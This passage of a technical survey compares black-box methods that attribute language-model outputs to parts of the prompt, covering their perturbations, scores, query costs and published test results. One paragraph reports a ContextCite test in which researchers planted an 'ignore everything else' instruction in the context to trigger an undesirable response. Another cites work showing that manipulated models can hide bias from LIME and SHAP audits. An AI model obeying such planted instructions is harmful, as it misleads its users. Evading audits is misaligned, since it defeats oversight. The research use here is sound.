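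Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that models may invent content when a prompt has words missing, which adds noise to the scores. The thesis adds that deleting words can break the grammar and push a model outside its natural range, and that linear surrogates may be too simple for image generators. Both works list causal checks as future work, to confirm whether an attribution "genuinely drives the model's behaviour", a question the faithfulness test should have answered.

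They also report that, with 60 perturbations, gSMILE took 171 seconds for GPT-3.5, 119 for Llama and 373 for Claude, 5% to 9% longer than LIME. For image editing, it took about 20 minutes with Instruct-Pix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo (19% and 24% longer than LIME, respectively) and under five minutes with Diffusers-Inpaint. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the extra time to the Wasserstein distance, but generating the outputs, which LIME also has to do, takes most of the total time. At the GPT-3.5 speed, the 1,024 perturbations used for the first maths instruction would take about 49 minutes.

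## Which other black-box methods explain generated output, and how do they compare?

Several other methods explain generated output by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. They differ from gSMILE in the unit they score, how they perturb the input, how they turn the output into a number, and how they calculate attributions.

MExGen (Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2024) scores sentences, then splits the important ones into phrases or words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences in a supplied document that led a model to write a given statement. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt. Rezaee and colleagues (August 2026) instead trained a separate network, ESCI, to predict which prompt sentences matter. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) and *XGRAG* (Li,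 Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) explain answers that draw on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes (such as diseases) and edges (such as "is a risk factor for").

| Method | Unit | Perturbation | Output score | Attribution | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gSMILE | Word | Deletes random sets of words | Word Mover's Distance from the original answer | Weighted linear regression | No |
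| MExGen | Sentence, then phrase or word | Removes up to three units at once | Choice of six | Regression (C-LIME) or local Shapley values (L-SHAP) | For one of the six scores |
| ContextCite | Usually sentence | Removes each unit with probability 1/2 | Log-odds of the original answer | Sparse linear regression | Yes |
| TokenSHAP | Token or longer string | Removes each token alone, plus random sets | Word overlap with the original answer | Difference between two averages | No |
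| ESCI | Sentence | None for the prompt it explains | Learned compatibility of prompt and answer | Trained network | No |
| KGRAG-Ex | Node, edge or sub-path | Removes one at a time | Whether the chosen option changes | Number of changes | No |
| XGRAG | Node or edge | Removes one at a time | Similarity to the original answer | Size of the change | No |

### The unit

Small units give detailed explanations but need many queries. MExGen tries to get detail only where it is useful:

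1. Split the input into sentences and score each one. (For very long inputs, the first units can be paragraphs or whole documents.)
2. Pick the most important sentences, either automatically or by asking the user. In the summarisation tests, the program picked at most three sentences whose scores passed a threshold. In the question-answering tests, it picked one.
3. Split those sentences into words, or into phrases of up to ten words based on their grammar. Leave the other sentences whole.
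4. Score the new mixture of units.

The first round can miss text that affects the answer. If one half of a sentence makes the original answer more likely and the other half makes it less likely, the whole sentence may score near zero, and MExGen will never split it.

ContextCite and ESCI also let the user choose which part of the output to explain, whereas gSMILE explains only the answer as a whole. ContextCite measures the probability of the chosen statement given the altered context and the earlier part of the original answer. But if the earlier part contains the same fact as the statement, the model can repeat it from there, and the context sentence it came from may look unimportant.

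### How much to remove at once

The simplest approach is leave-one-out, which removes units one at a time. It fails when the input is redundant. Suppose two sentences in a report both give the date of a merger, and the model outputs the correct date with probability 0.9 if the input contains at least one of them and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a score of zero, although the answer depends on them.

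ContextCite removes about half of the sentences each time, so about a quarter of its queries leave out both. Each sentence then gets a score of about 2.2 on ContextCite's log-odds scale. *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation, describes ContextCite as another such approximation, but in this example ContextCite and leave-one-out disagree completely.

MExGen's methods fall in between. C-LIME removes up to three units from anywhere in the input. L-SHAP also removes up to three, but only from among a unit and its two neighbours on each side, so it never removes both merger sentences together if they are far apart. C-LIME can remove both, but 50 sentences form 1,225 pairs, and its usual 500 queries may not include the right pair.

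Removing only a few units has the advantage of keeping the altered input close to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried replacing the removed units with other words but found no measurable benefit over deletion. *LIME-LLM* takes the replacement idea further.

### Turning the answer into a number

MExGen offers six output scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | How likely the model is to produce the original answer from the altered prompt |
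| Sim | Similarity between the embeddings of the new and original answers |
| BERTScore | How well the tokens of the two answers match, using embeddings that depend on context |
| BARTScore | How likely a separate model is to produce the original answer from the new one |
| SUMM | Nearly the same as BARTScore, with a summarisation model |
| Log NLI | How strongly a model trained to judge logical implication predicts that the two answers imply each other |

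Only Log Prob needs token probabilities from the model under study. If $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original answer and $x$ is the altered prompt, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

ContextCite multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability $p$ of the whole answer or statement, then takes the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as its score. Log-odds suit a linear surrogate better than probabilities because they aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1. For a long answer, $p$ is tiny and the log-odds are almost equal to $\log p$. ContextCite's score is then nearly $\ell$ times MExGen's, so both should rank the units the same way.

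Scoring the original answer avoids the random variation of sampling a new answer for every mask. It also takes less compute, because the model only has to process the answer, not generate one. But the score falls even when a deletion changes only the model's likely wording and not the meaning. Scoring also requires more access than many interfaces provide. Some return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which may no longer include every token of the original answer after a deletion.

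Text-only scores avoid this problem but have their own weaknesses. TokenSHAP uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each answer and gives less weight to common ones, so replacing words with synonyms produces a large change in the score. Log NLI is the score most likely to detect a change from "safe" to "dangerous" in an answer about a medicine, because the two answers contradict each other.

The choice of score affects the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that attributions based on SUMM and Log Prob had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for news summaries and 0.78 for question answering. Log Prob explanations did well on all three scores used to evaluate them, so the researchers recommend Log Prob when probabilities are available. Of the scores that don't need probabilities, BERTScore came closest to the Log Prob results for news summaries.

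### Calculating the attributions

C-LIME fits a linear regression to ten perturbations per unit. It groups inputs by the number of units removed and gives each group the same total weight. If at most three units are removed, the original input is one of four groups and carries a quarter of the weight. This pulls the surrogate towards the correct value for the original input, whereas gSMILE's surrogate can predict a nonzero distance between the original prompt and itself.

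L-SHAP averages the effect of removing a unit over different sets of nearby units that are already missing:

$$\xi_s = \sum_{A} \frac{S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}}$$

Here $\xi_s$ is the attribution of unit $s$, $A$ is a set of up to two of its neighbours, $x^{(A)}$ is the input without those neighbours, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of such sets of size $|A|$.

ContextCite fits its regression with the Lasso, which LIME also uses to limit an explanation to a few words. This works because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the context. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because two of the sentences were responsible for most of the answer. An ordinary regression would need at least 99 masks to determine its coefficients. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens.

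TokenSHAP compares the average similarity to the original answer when a token is present with the average when it is absent. Despite the method's name, this does not give Shapley values, even if it tries every combination. It weights all combinations equally, whereas the Shapley formula weights all combination sizes equally. The result is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. If an answer appears only when three words are all present, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4. TokenSHAP rescales its scores afterwards, which removes this difference, but with four or more tokens the two measures can also rank tokens differently. (Other Shapley-based methods for language models include llmSHAP, MaxShapley and FeatureSHAP.)

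TokenSHAP always tests the prompts that have one token missing. If it tests only those, it ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. The algorithm printed in the paper would always test only those, because it limits the number of combinations to the number of tokens. The experiments must have used a different version, since they vary the share of all combinations that the method samples. Sampling began to improve on the leave-one-out version when that share reached 40%, which is about 420,000 queries for a 20-token prompt.

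### How well MExGen did in tests

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarising news articles, 100 each from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on answering 200 questions about short passages from SQuAD. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the output score fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software library, received at least as many queries as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

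| Task and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, by 37% to 39% of PartitionSHAP's score for DistilBart but only 3% to 7% for the other two models. L-SHAP did better than C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail with DistilBart, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently outperformed all the other methods. Leave-one-out came close to C-LIME in three of the five rows and needs only a tenth as many queries for the same units. All three language models are small or old by current standards.

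These tests use the same output score to produce and evaluate the explanations, which could favour MExGen over methods designed for other purposes. But C-LIME could beat PartitionSHAP even when C-LIME used BERTScore and the evaluation used Log Prob. These tests provide better evidence than gSMILE's agreement with human keywords because they check how the model responds when the highlighted text is removed.

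The researchers also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, using ten XSUM articles and DistilBart's summaries of them. When asked which explanation better showed how the model produced the summary, 55% to 60% chose BERTScore and about 35% chose Log Prob. Participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP. They had no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, or between sentence-level and mixed explanations.

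These ratings do not match the automated results, in which C-LIME and L-SHAP scored equally on XSUM with DistilBart, and both scored well above PartitionSHAP. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that nothing may sometimes be lost with text-only access, because people preferred BERTScore. But participants could judge only plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted text looked like a sensible basis for the summary, and the paper acknowledges that the survey measured perceptions.

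Later work has focused on reducing computation. *AttriBoT* also scores text hierarchically, and can replace the model under study with a smaller one, though smaller models gave less faithful attributions. ESCI does nearly all its computation during training.

### Tests of ContextCite and TokenSHAP

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers from two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how much less likely a statement became when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. Attention weights came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi. The second measure favours ContextCite somewhat,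 because the method is fitted to the same kind of random removal.

A test with planted instructions is more convincing because the researchers knew what caused the output. They added text to the context, such as an instruction to ignore everything else, that made the model give an undesirable response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Planted instructions are an easy case, though, since a single passage controls the whole response.

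The evidence for TokenSHAP is much weaker. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the method gave them lower scores than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should give a difference of about zero, so the 0.017 suggests that chance or something in the set-up could account for about half of TokenSHAP's result. They also claim that TokenSHAP agrees better with human judgements and is more consistent, but this experiment doesn't test either claim.

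### ESCI and black-box LIME

Rezaee and colleagues train ESCI in two stages. They first collect 20,000 prompts and answers from the model under study and train an energy-based model on them. This is a network that gives a low number, called the energy, to a prompt and answer that fit together and a high number to mismatched pairs. They then train a second network to choose the prompt sentences that fit a given answer sentence, by minimising

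$$E(\tilde{x}, y_T) - E(x - \tilde{x}, y_T) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

$E$ is the energy, $y_T$ is the answer sentence, $\tilde{x}$ is the chosen part of the prompt, and $x - \tilde{x}$ is the rest. The last term penalises large values of $m$, the weights of the chosen sentences. Training therefore favours a small set of sentences that fits the answer and leaves a remainder that doesn't.

After training, ESCI explains a new prompt without querying the language model, so it never tests what the model would do without a particular sentence. It relies instead on patterns learned from other prompts, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its attributions as observational rather than causal.

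The comparison between ESCI and a sentence-level, text-only version of LIME used WikiBio, where a model writes a short biography from a list of facts. For each explanation, the model was given only the selected facts, then only the remaining ones, and each time the test measured how well the target sentence was preserved. The faithfulness gap is the first score minus the second, so higher is better. The table gives the gap for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order.

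| Method | Logical implication | Sentence similarity | Probability of the target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108, 0.228 | 0.023, 0.023 | 0.124, 0.204 |
| Black-box LIME | 0.131, 0.250 | 0.301, 0.298 | 0.421, 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060, 0.180 | 0.240, 0.247 | 0.725, 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244, −0.283 | −0.107, −0.152 | −0.180, −0.130 |

LIME did better than ESCI on all three measures for both models. Its lead was small for logical implication, which Rezaee and colleagues consider the best measure, and large for the other two. They attribute the large leads to word overlap. That makes sense for string matching, which looks for facts that share words with the target sentence. It is less convincing for LIME, which uses BERTScore to compare new answers with the target sentence and never compares the facts with the answer.

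The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. A method that selected every fact would probably do very well, because the model would write much the same biography from all the facts and could not write it without them. The results don't include how many facts each method selected, so LIME may lead partly because it selected more.

The experiment also included a version of LIME that used token probabilities. With Llama, this version's gap on logical implication was 0.149, compared with 0.131 for the text-only version. Leaving out the probabilities made little difference, at least on this simple task.

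### Removing parts of a knowledge graph

Some systems retrieve information from a knowledge graph before answering. Removing a node or an edge from the graph tests how one fact affects the answer, without leaving a broken sentence in the source text.

KGRAG-Ex answers multiple-choice medical questions. It finds the shortest path in a knowledge graph between the concepts in a question, turns the path into text, and gives the text to a language model. To explain the answer, it removes nodes, edges or longer pieces of the path and checks whether the answer changes. One question was about the term for a baby's underdeveloped lungs that result from a chain of earlier defects. With the full path, the model chose "an association". Without the node for high blood pressure in the lungs, it chose "a sequence", the standard medical term, so the explanation had identified a fact that was misleading the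 model.

Balanos and colleagues report that removing longer pieces had the strongest effect, in 57 of 128 cases from one dataset and 23 of 37 from another. But the counts for nodes, edges and longer pieces add up to 128 and 37, so they appear to show how the cases divide among the three types. They don't show how often a removal changed the answer. The researchers did not test whether the explanations were correct.

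XGRAG first merges duplicate nodes, such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson". It then removes one node or edge at a time and measures how much the answer changes. Li and colleagues compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex on questions about stories and trivia. RAG-Ex is an earlier method that removes words or sentences from retrieved text.

| Method | F1 | Precision in the top 10% | Precision in the top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
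| RAG-Ex, words | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| XGRAG, nodes | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| RAG-Ex, sentences | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| XGRAG, edges | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Li and colleagues conclude that XGRAG did better on every measure, but RAG-Ex had higher precision in the comparison where it removed sentences and XGRAG removed edges. A more serious problem is that they counted a node or edge as important if its text was similar to the model's answer. A method could get a perfect score by ranking everything by that similarity, without removing anything. The test shows that XGRAG tends to highlight parts of the graph that resemble the answer, which is a form of plausibility. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this way of judging importance may introduce bias.

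*Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation with KG-SMILE* (2025), from the SMILE group, extends SMILE to answers based on knowledge graphs. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* lists it among the publications.

### How many queries each method needs

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences of 20 tokens each. The table shows how many altered prompts each method would need with the settings described above.

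| Method | Scoring tokens | Scoring sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 50 |
| L-SHAP | About 9,000 | About 450 |
| C-LIME | 10,000 | 500 |
| LIME, as Rezaee and colleagues ran it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ContextCite | No fixed number | 32 to 256 |
| gSMILE, minimum for a unique fit | 1,001 | 51 |

The figure for L-SHAP assumes that neighbouring units share queries. The figures for gSMILE equal the number of coefficients plus one for the constant, and a reliable fit would need many more queries. MExGen can use fewer queries by splitting only some sentences into words. Scoring 50 sentences and then splitting the top three into 20 words each would take 500 queries in the first round and 1,070 in the second, compared with 10,000 if it split every sentence.

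The queries also differ in how many tokens the model must read and generate. Leave-one-out sends the model about a million tokens when it scores tokens and 49,000 when it scores sentences. Each ContextCite mask removes about half the text, so 32 masks send about 16,000 tokens, plus the original answer each time. ContextCite also needs no new answers. With a text-only score, C-LIME's 500 queries would produce 500 new answers, or 100,000 tokens if each answer has 200.

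ESCI takes 20,000 queries to train but needs none for a new prompt, while LIME, at 1,000 queries per prompt, reaches the same total after 20 prompts. However, the tested versions of ESCI could handle at most 20 or 24 sentences, so they would truncate this prompt.

KGRAG-Ex needed 19 or 20 calls per question, compared with 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex, and used 40% to 48% fewer tokens. These figures don't include building the graph, for which a language model had to extract 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges from medical articles.

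### Which methods have met head to head?

Most of these comparisons are between a new method and an older or simpler one. MExGen was compared with PartitionSHAP and, in one setting, with a version of LIME from the Captum software library. ContextCite was compared with leave-one-out and with methods that use attention or gradients, and it was later used as a baseline for *AttriBoT*. TokenSHAP was compared only with random scores and a language model's own ratings. None of these tests compares MExGen, ContextCite and TokenSHAP with one another.

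None of them includes gSMILE either. The RoPE-LIME experiment on 50 exam questions is the outside test that does, and in it gSMILE ranked the labelled words worse than chance. A fairer comparison would be easy to set up, because Word Mover's Distance turns an answer into a number, as MExGen's six output scores do. Researchers could add it to MExGen as a seventh score and test all seven with the same prompts, units and number of queries.

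## What goes wrong when the altered prompts are unnatural?

Deleting a word from a prompt removes the word's meaning, but it can also leave an unnatural sentence. Such a sentence is off-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model learned from. The change in the output then reflects both the lost meaning and the unnatural wording, and the attribution does not separate the two effects.

Suppose a user pastes in an email and writes "Summarise this email without naming the client". The table shows how a model might respond when one word is missing. The output distances are made up.

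| Deleted word | Remaining prompt | Response | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| this | Summarise email without naming the client | The same summary | 0 |
| without | Summarise this email naming the client | The same summary plus the client's name | 0.05 |
| naming | Summarise this email without the client | A summary that omits everything about the client | 0.4 |
| client | Summarise this email without naming the | A question about the missing word | 0.9 |
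| Summarise | This email without naming the client | A question about what to do with the email | 0.9 |

"Client" and "Summarise" tie for first place because deleting either word made the model ask a question, and any question is about equally far from a summary. If the user had written "without naming anyone", the model might have returned almost the same summary, at a distance of 0.1. Most of the 0.9 for "client" would then be due to the unfinished sentence.

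Deleting "without" causes a different problem, because the remaining prompt is natural enough but reverses the instruction about names. The score therefore measures the effect of reversing that instruction, when the user may have wanted to know the effect of removing it.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* that ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify film reviews with words missing, so they told it to give its best guess even if the sentence made no sense. This fix is reasonable for classification, but when the model generates open-ended text, the added instruction may itself change the answer.

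Broken text can also push a model towards a default answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With complete sentences, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the items in MNLI, one of the datasets. After the researchers removed all nouns, this rose to 87%. On its raw answers, the model kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. Correcting for its preference for one answer raised this to 49%, so much of the apparent loss came from that preference.

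Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call such a shift missingness bias and measure it as

$$\sum_c P'(c)\,\log\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of complete inputs that get answer $c$ and $P'(c)$ is the share of altered inputs that do. If two answers are equally common for complete inputs but one of them makes up 90% for altered inputs, the bias is 0.37. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly detected a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. That is clearly a fault. But the measure also counts reasonable shifts as bias, since a model should answer "healthy" more often when the alterations hide the tumour.

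### When is a deletion a valid test?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, credit Hase and colleagues (2021) with showing that deletion-based tests don't separate an explanation's faithfulness from the damage done by broken input. The 2021 paper argues that if a model's training data contain no incomplete inputs, its response to them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Two models could then agree on every complete input but react differently to fragments, and LIME would explain the same answer in two different ways. Readers expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, not the effects of its starting weights. Hase and colleagues proposed training models on incomplete inputs too.

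Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this idea into a formal requirement. They call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone alters the input.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered that kind of alteration.

A surrogate with an R² of 1 would meet the first condition for the masks it was fitted to, but could still fail the second. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a model trained to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word to explain an answer gives it the kind of input it was trained on.

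The validity condition is useful but hard to apply to a closed model, because users can neither change nor inspect its training. The condition is also a matter of degree. Web text includes headlines, notes and search queries, so "Summarise email without naming the client" is probably much closer to a model's training data than "Summarise this email without naming the".

Sridhar and colleagues suggest a fix that needs less computation and leaves the model unchanged. They fit a correction, $Wz + b$, to the model's scores for the possible answers, $z$, so that the answers to altered inputs match the answers to complete ones as closely as possible. This reduced missingness bias in medical tests, which included exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, and improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans. But it requires a fixed set of answers and access to their scores, so it doesn't work for a free-text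 summary. The explanation also describes the corrected model, which may differ from the one people use.

The problem also matters for auditing. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that when a model behaves differently on altered inputs than on real ones, LIME and SHAP explanations can be misleading and hide the model's reliance on race or gender. SMILE resisted this better than LIME but worse than SHAP in the manipulated-model test described earlier.

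### Filling the gaps with LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* replaces words instead of deleting them. For each mask, a language model writes one new sentence that copies the kept words and fills the gaps with new ones. The other steps follow LIME, except for a different locality weight. LLiMe, an earlier method, instead paraphrases freely and may change the grammar, vocabulary and tone all at once.

In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 sentences per input. Ten were neutral rewrites, meant to preserve the classifier's answer, and ten were boundary rewrites, meant to change it. For "The plot is terrible" with the last word masked, a neutral rewrite might be "The plot is dreadful" and a boundary rewrite "The plot is wonderful". The locality weight averages two measures of similarity to the original, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings.

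The tests used BERT classifiers and 50 examples from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (social media posts) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not). The researchers kept only examples that the classifier got right, and restricted HateXplain to hateful or offensive posts and CoLA to unacceptable sentences. The table shows each method's AUROC, measured against the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. Integrated Gradients is the only method in the table that uses the model's internals.

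| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the highest AUROC on all three datasets, beating LIME by 34% to 135%. But LIME's results are suspiciously low. If broken text had only made its scores noisy, its AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.255 means that LIME usually ranked the marked words below the others.

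A reversed sign could explain this. LIME's software explains class 1 by default, which is usually "acceptable" for CoLA, "normal" for HateXplain and "positive" for SST-2. If the researchers kept this default, LIME explained the wrong class for every CoLA and HateXplain example and for about half of the SST-2 examples. This would produce two results well below 0.5 and one close to it, as in the table. Reversing the rankings would raise LIME's AUROC to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's. The researchers report using the official code with default parameters, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. LIME-LLM's lead of 0.05 to 0.15 over PartitionSHAP is probably a better guide to the benefit of rewriting.

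Even that lead is only evidence of plausibility, and Claude's knowledge of which words people find important can influence the explanation. The boundary rewrites mask words chosen because they are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. If Claude always replaces "terrible" to make a review positive and never replaces "plot", the regression will attribute the change to "terrible" and provide no evidence about "plot", even if the classifier also relies on that word. A useful control would be to ask Claude to rate the words directly, without querying the classifier. If those ratings matched people's choices equally well, we could learn little about the classifier from the AUROC.

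The choice of rewriter also affects the results. Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the AUROC on SST-2 from 0.681 to 0.578 with the same classifier. With Gemini 3 Flash, the AUROC was 0.682 on SST-2 and rose to 0.659 on HateXplain. Using shared words alone did better than averaging the two similarities on CoLA (0.622), and using embeddings alone did better on SST-2 (0.697), although the researchers conclude that averaging consistently helps.

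LIME-LLM is fairly quick for short texts. Each explanation took one call to Claude and about 23 seconds, while LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours for the 150 examples. LLiMe also failed on 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. LIME-LLM's twenty queries to the black box would suit an expensive text generator, but the researchers did not test one. Boundary rewrites would need a new definition for text generators, because free text has no opposite label to aim for.

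### What each replacement tests

Rewriting makes the prompts more natural, but the choice of "nearby" sentences then depends on a second model, and each new word adds content as well as removing some. If a sentiment model gives "The plot is terrible" a score of 0.1, "The plot is poor" 0.15 and "The plot is wonderful" 0.9, replacing "terrible" changes the score by either 0.05 or 0.8. Both numbers are correct, but each depends on the replacement word, so neither measures the contribution of "terrible" on its own.

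The common replacements therefore answer different questions, shown here for "Summarise" in the email example.

| Replacement | Altered prompt begins | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | This email… | What happens if the word is missing? | The model may react to the broken sentence |
| Neutral placeholder | ____ this email… | What happens if the model can see a gap but not the word? | The gap may attract attention or invite a guess |
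| Synonym | Condense this email… | Does the exact wording matter if the meaning stays the same? | It can't show whether the meaning matters |
| Fluent rewrite | Translate this email… | What happens if a different word is there? | The result depends on the new word |

Researchers disagree about whether to replace words with placeholders. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a special mask marker and argues that this removes the words' meaning without creating off-distribution inputs. Basu and Chakraborty avoid masking in ordinary language models because it leads to degenerate outputs. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition helps resolve this disagreement, since a marker is familiar only to a model that saw it in training. Even then, a model trained to fill gaps may infer the hidden word from its neighbours. A placeholder also shows where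 text has been removed. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether language models notice missing text, found that they did better when a placeholder marked the spot.

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) offers deletion or replacement with a "neutral" word chosen by GPT-4o mini, which should fit the sentence but carry little meaning. Replacement works best when such a word exists, such as "person" for "client". It is hard to find a substitute for "without" that neither keeps the restriction nor reverses it.

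Synonyms are a useful control. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models can be so sensitive to form that removing a comma changes the answer. If swapping in the synonym "Condense" changes the summary as much as swapping in "Translate" does, the effect of "Translate" can't safely be attributed to its meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that synthetic text may contain hidden patterns that a model responds to, so even a fluent rewrite may not be a clean test.

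Whether words are deleted or replaced can even reverse the verdict on an explanation. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the words an explanation ranked highest preserved a model's answer better than random words did. For one Llama 3.2 model on a sentence-comparison task, the explanation beat 86% of random choices when they deleted the remaining words, but only 43% when they replaced them with words from other examples. The replacements also produced unnatural text. In one illustration, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" became "gorgeous a seductive an".

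A simpler option is to delete larger units. Removing a sentence from a report usually leaves readable text, which may be one reason Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no measurable benefit from replacing text instead of deleting it in MExGen. Deleting whole sentences doesn't help with a one-sentence instruction, and it can still break references, for example when the next sentence begins with "It".

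### Do modern language models tolerate broken text?

One counterargument is that much of this concern dates from older classifiers, while modern language models handle typos and missing words well. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) provide some support for this in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*. They gradually deleted words from 50 programming problems and gave what remained to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After ten rounds of deletion, the models still produced code that passed the original tests in about 85% of cases. Ismailov and Asanova put the total loss at 90% of the prompt, but they also describe each round as removing 10% of the remaining words, which would add up to 65%, still most of the prompt.

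However, the prompts kept descriptive function names, which helped the models. Replacing these with a neutral name cut the median pass rate to 65%. The problems came from LeetCode, a popular practice site, so the models had probably seen many of them in training and may have recognised them and supplied the rest from memory. When the researchers instead reversed a key word, such as changing "max" to "min", only 54% of the answers stopped passing the original tests.

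This kind of tolerance creates a problem for attribution, because a model that silently restores a deleted word makes the word look unimportant. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) includes the task of proving or disproving that the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. Without "rational", the statement is false, since the square root of 2 times itself is 2. But models put the word back and answered the original question. A deletion-based method would give "rational" a score near zero, although the truth of the statement depends on it.

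Newer models do not always tolerate damaged text better than older ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared their eight language models with RoBERTa, a 2019 model they had trained for the task. With all nouns removed, RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, while the eight kept 36% to 70%. On RTE, a similar but smaller dataset, RoBERTa kept 19%, less than seven of the eight. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70%.

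These figures don't measure tolerance alone, because removing the nouns also removes information needed for the answer. Some of the remaining accuracy came from clues in how people wrote the test sentences, such as negation in contradictions. On new items that none of the eight models could have seen, all of them kept more of their accuracy when the items contained such clues. If an answer stays the same after words are deleted, the model may therefore be using a clue that remains, even if it relied on the deleted words when it read the complete prompt.

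## Do repeated runs and different methods give the same explanation?

Two runs of the same analysis can score a word differently because the program drew different masks, or because the generator answered the same altered prompt in a different way. Even with identical masks and answers, the scores can change if the user picks another width for the locality weights (often called the kernel width) or another tool for turning answers into numbers. A user can check each of these separately:

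| Source of variation | How to check it | New answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of masks | Draw new masks and refit | Yes |
| Random generation | Query the same masks again and refit | Yes |
| Kernel width | Refit the stored results with other widths | No |
| Scoring tool | Score the stored answers with another tool and refit | No |

Published tests rarely separate the effects of masks from those of generation. The ten-run spread that Dehghani and colleagues report for gSMILE includes both. Geo-SMILE's five-seed check involves no generation noise, because XGBoost always makes the same prediction for the same input.

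### Error from random masks

Suppose that each mask keeps each word with probability 1/2, that all masks count equally, and that the surrogate typically misses the recorded scores by $s$. A word's coefficient is then roughly the average score with the word minus the average score without it, and each average uses about half of the $n$ masks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is therefore about

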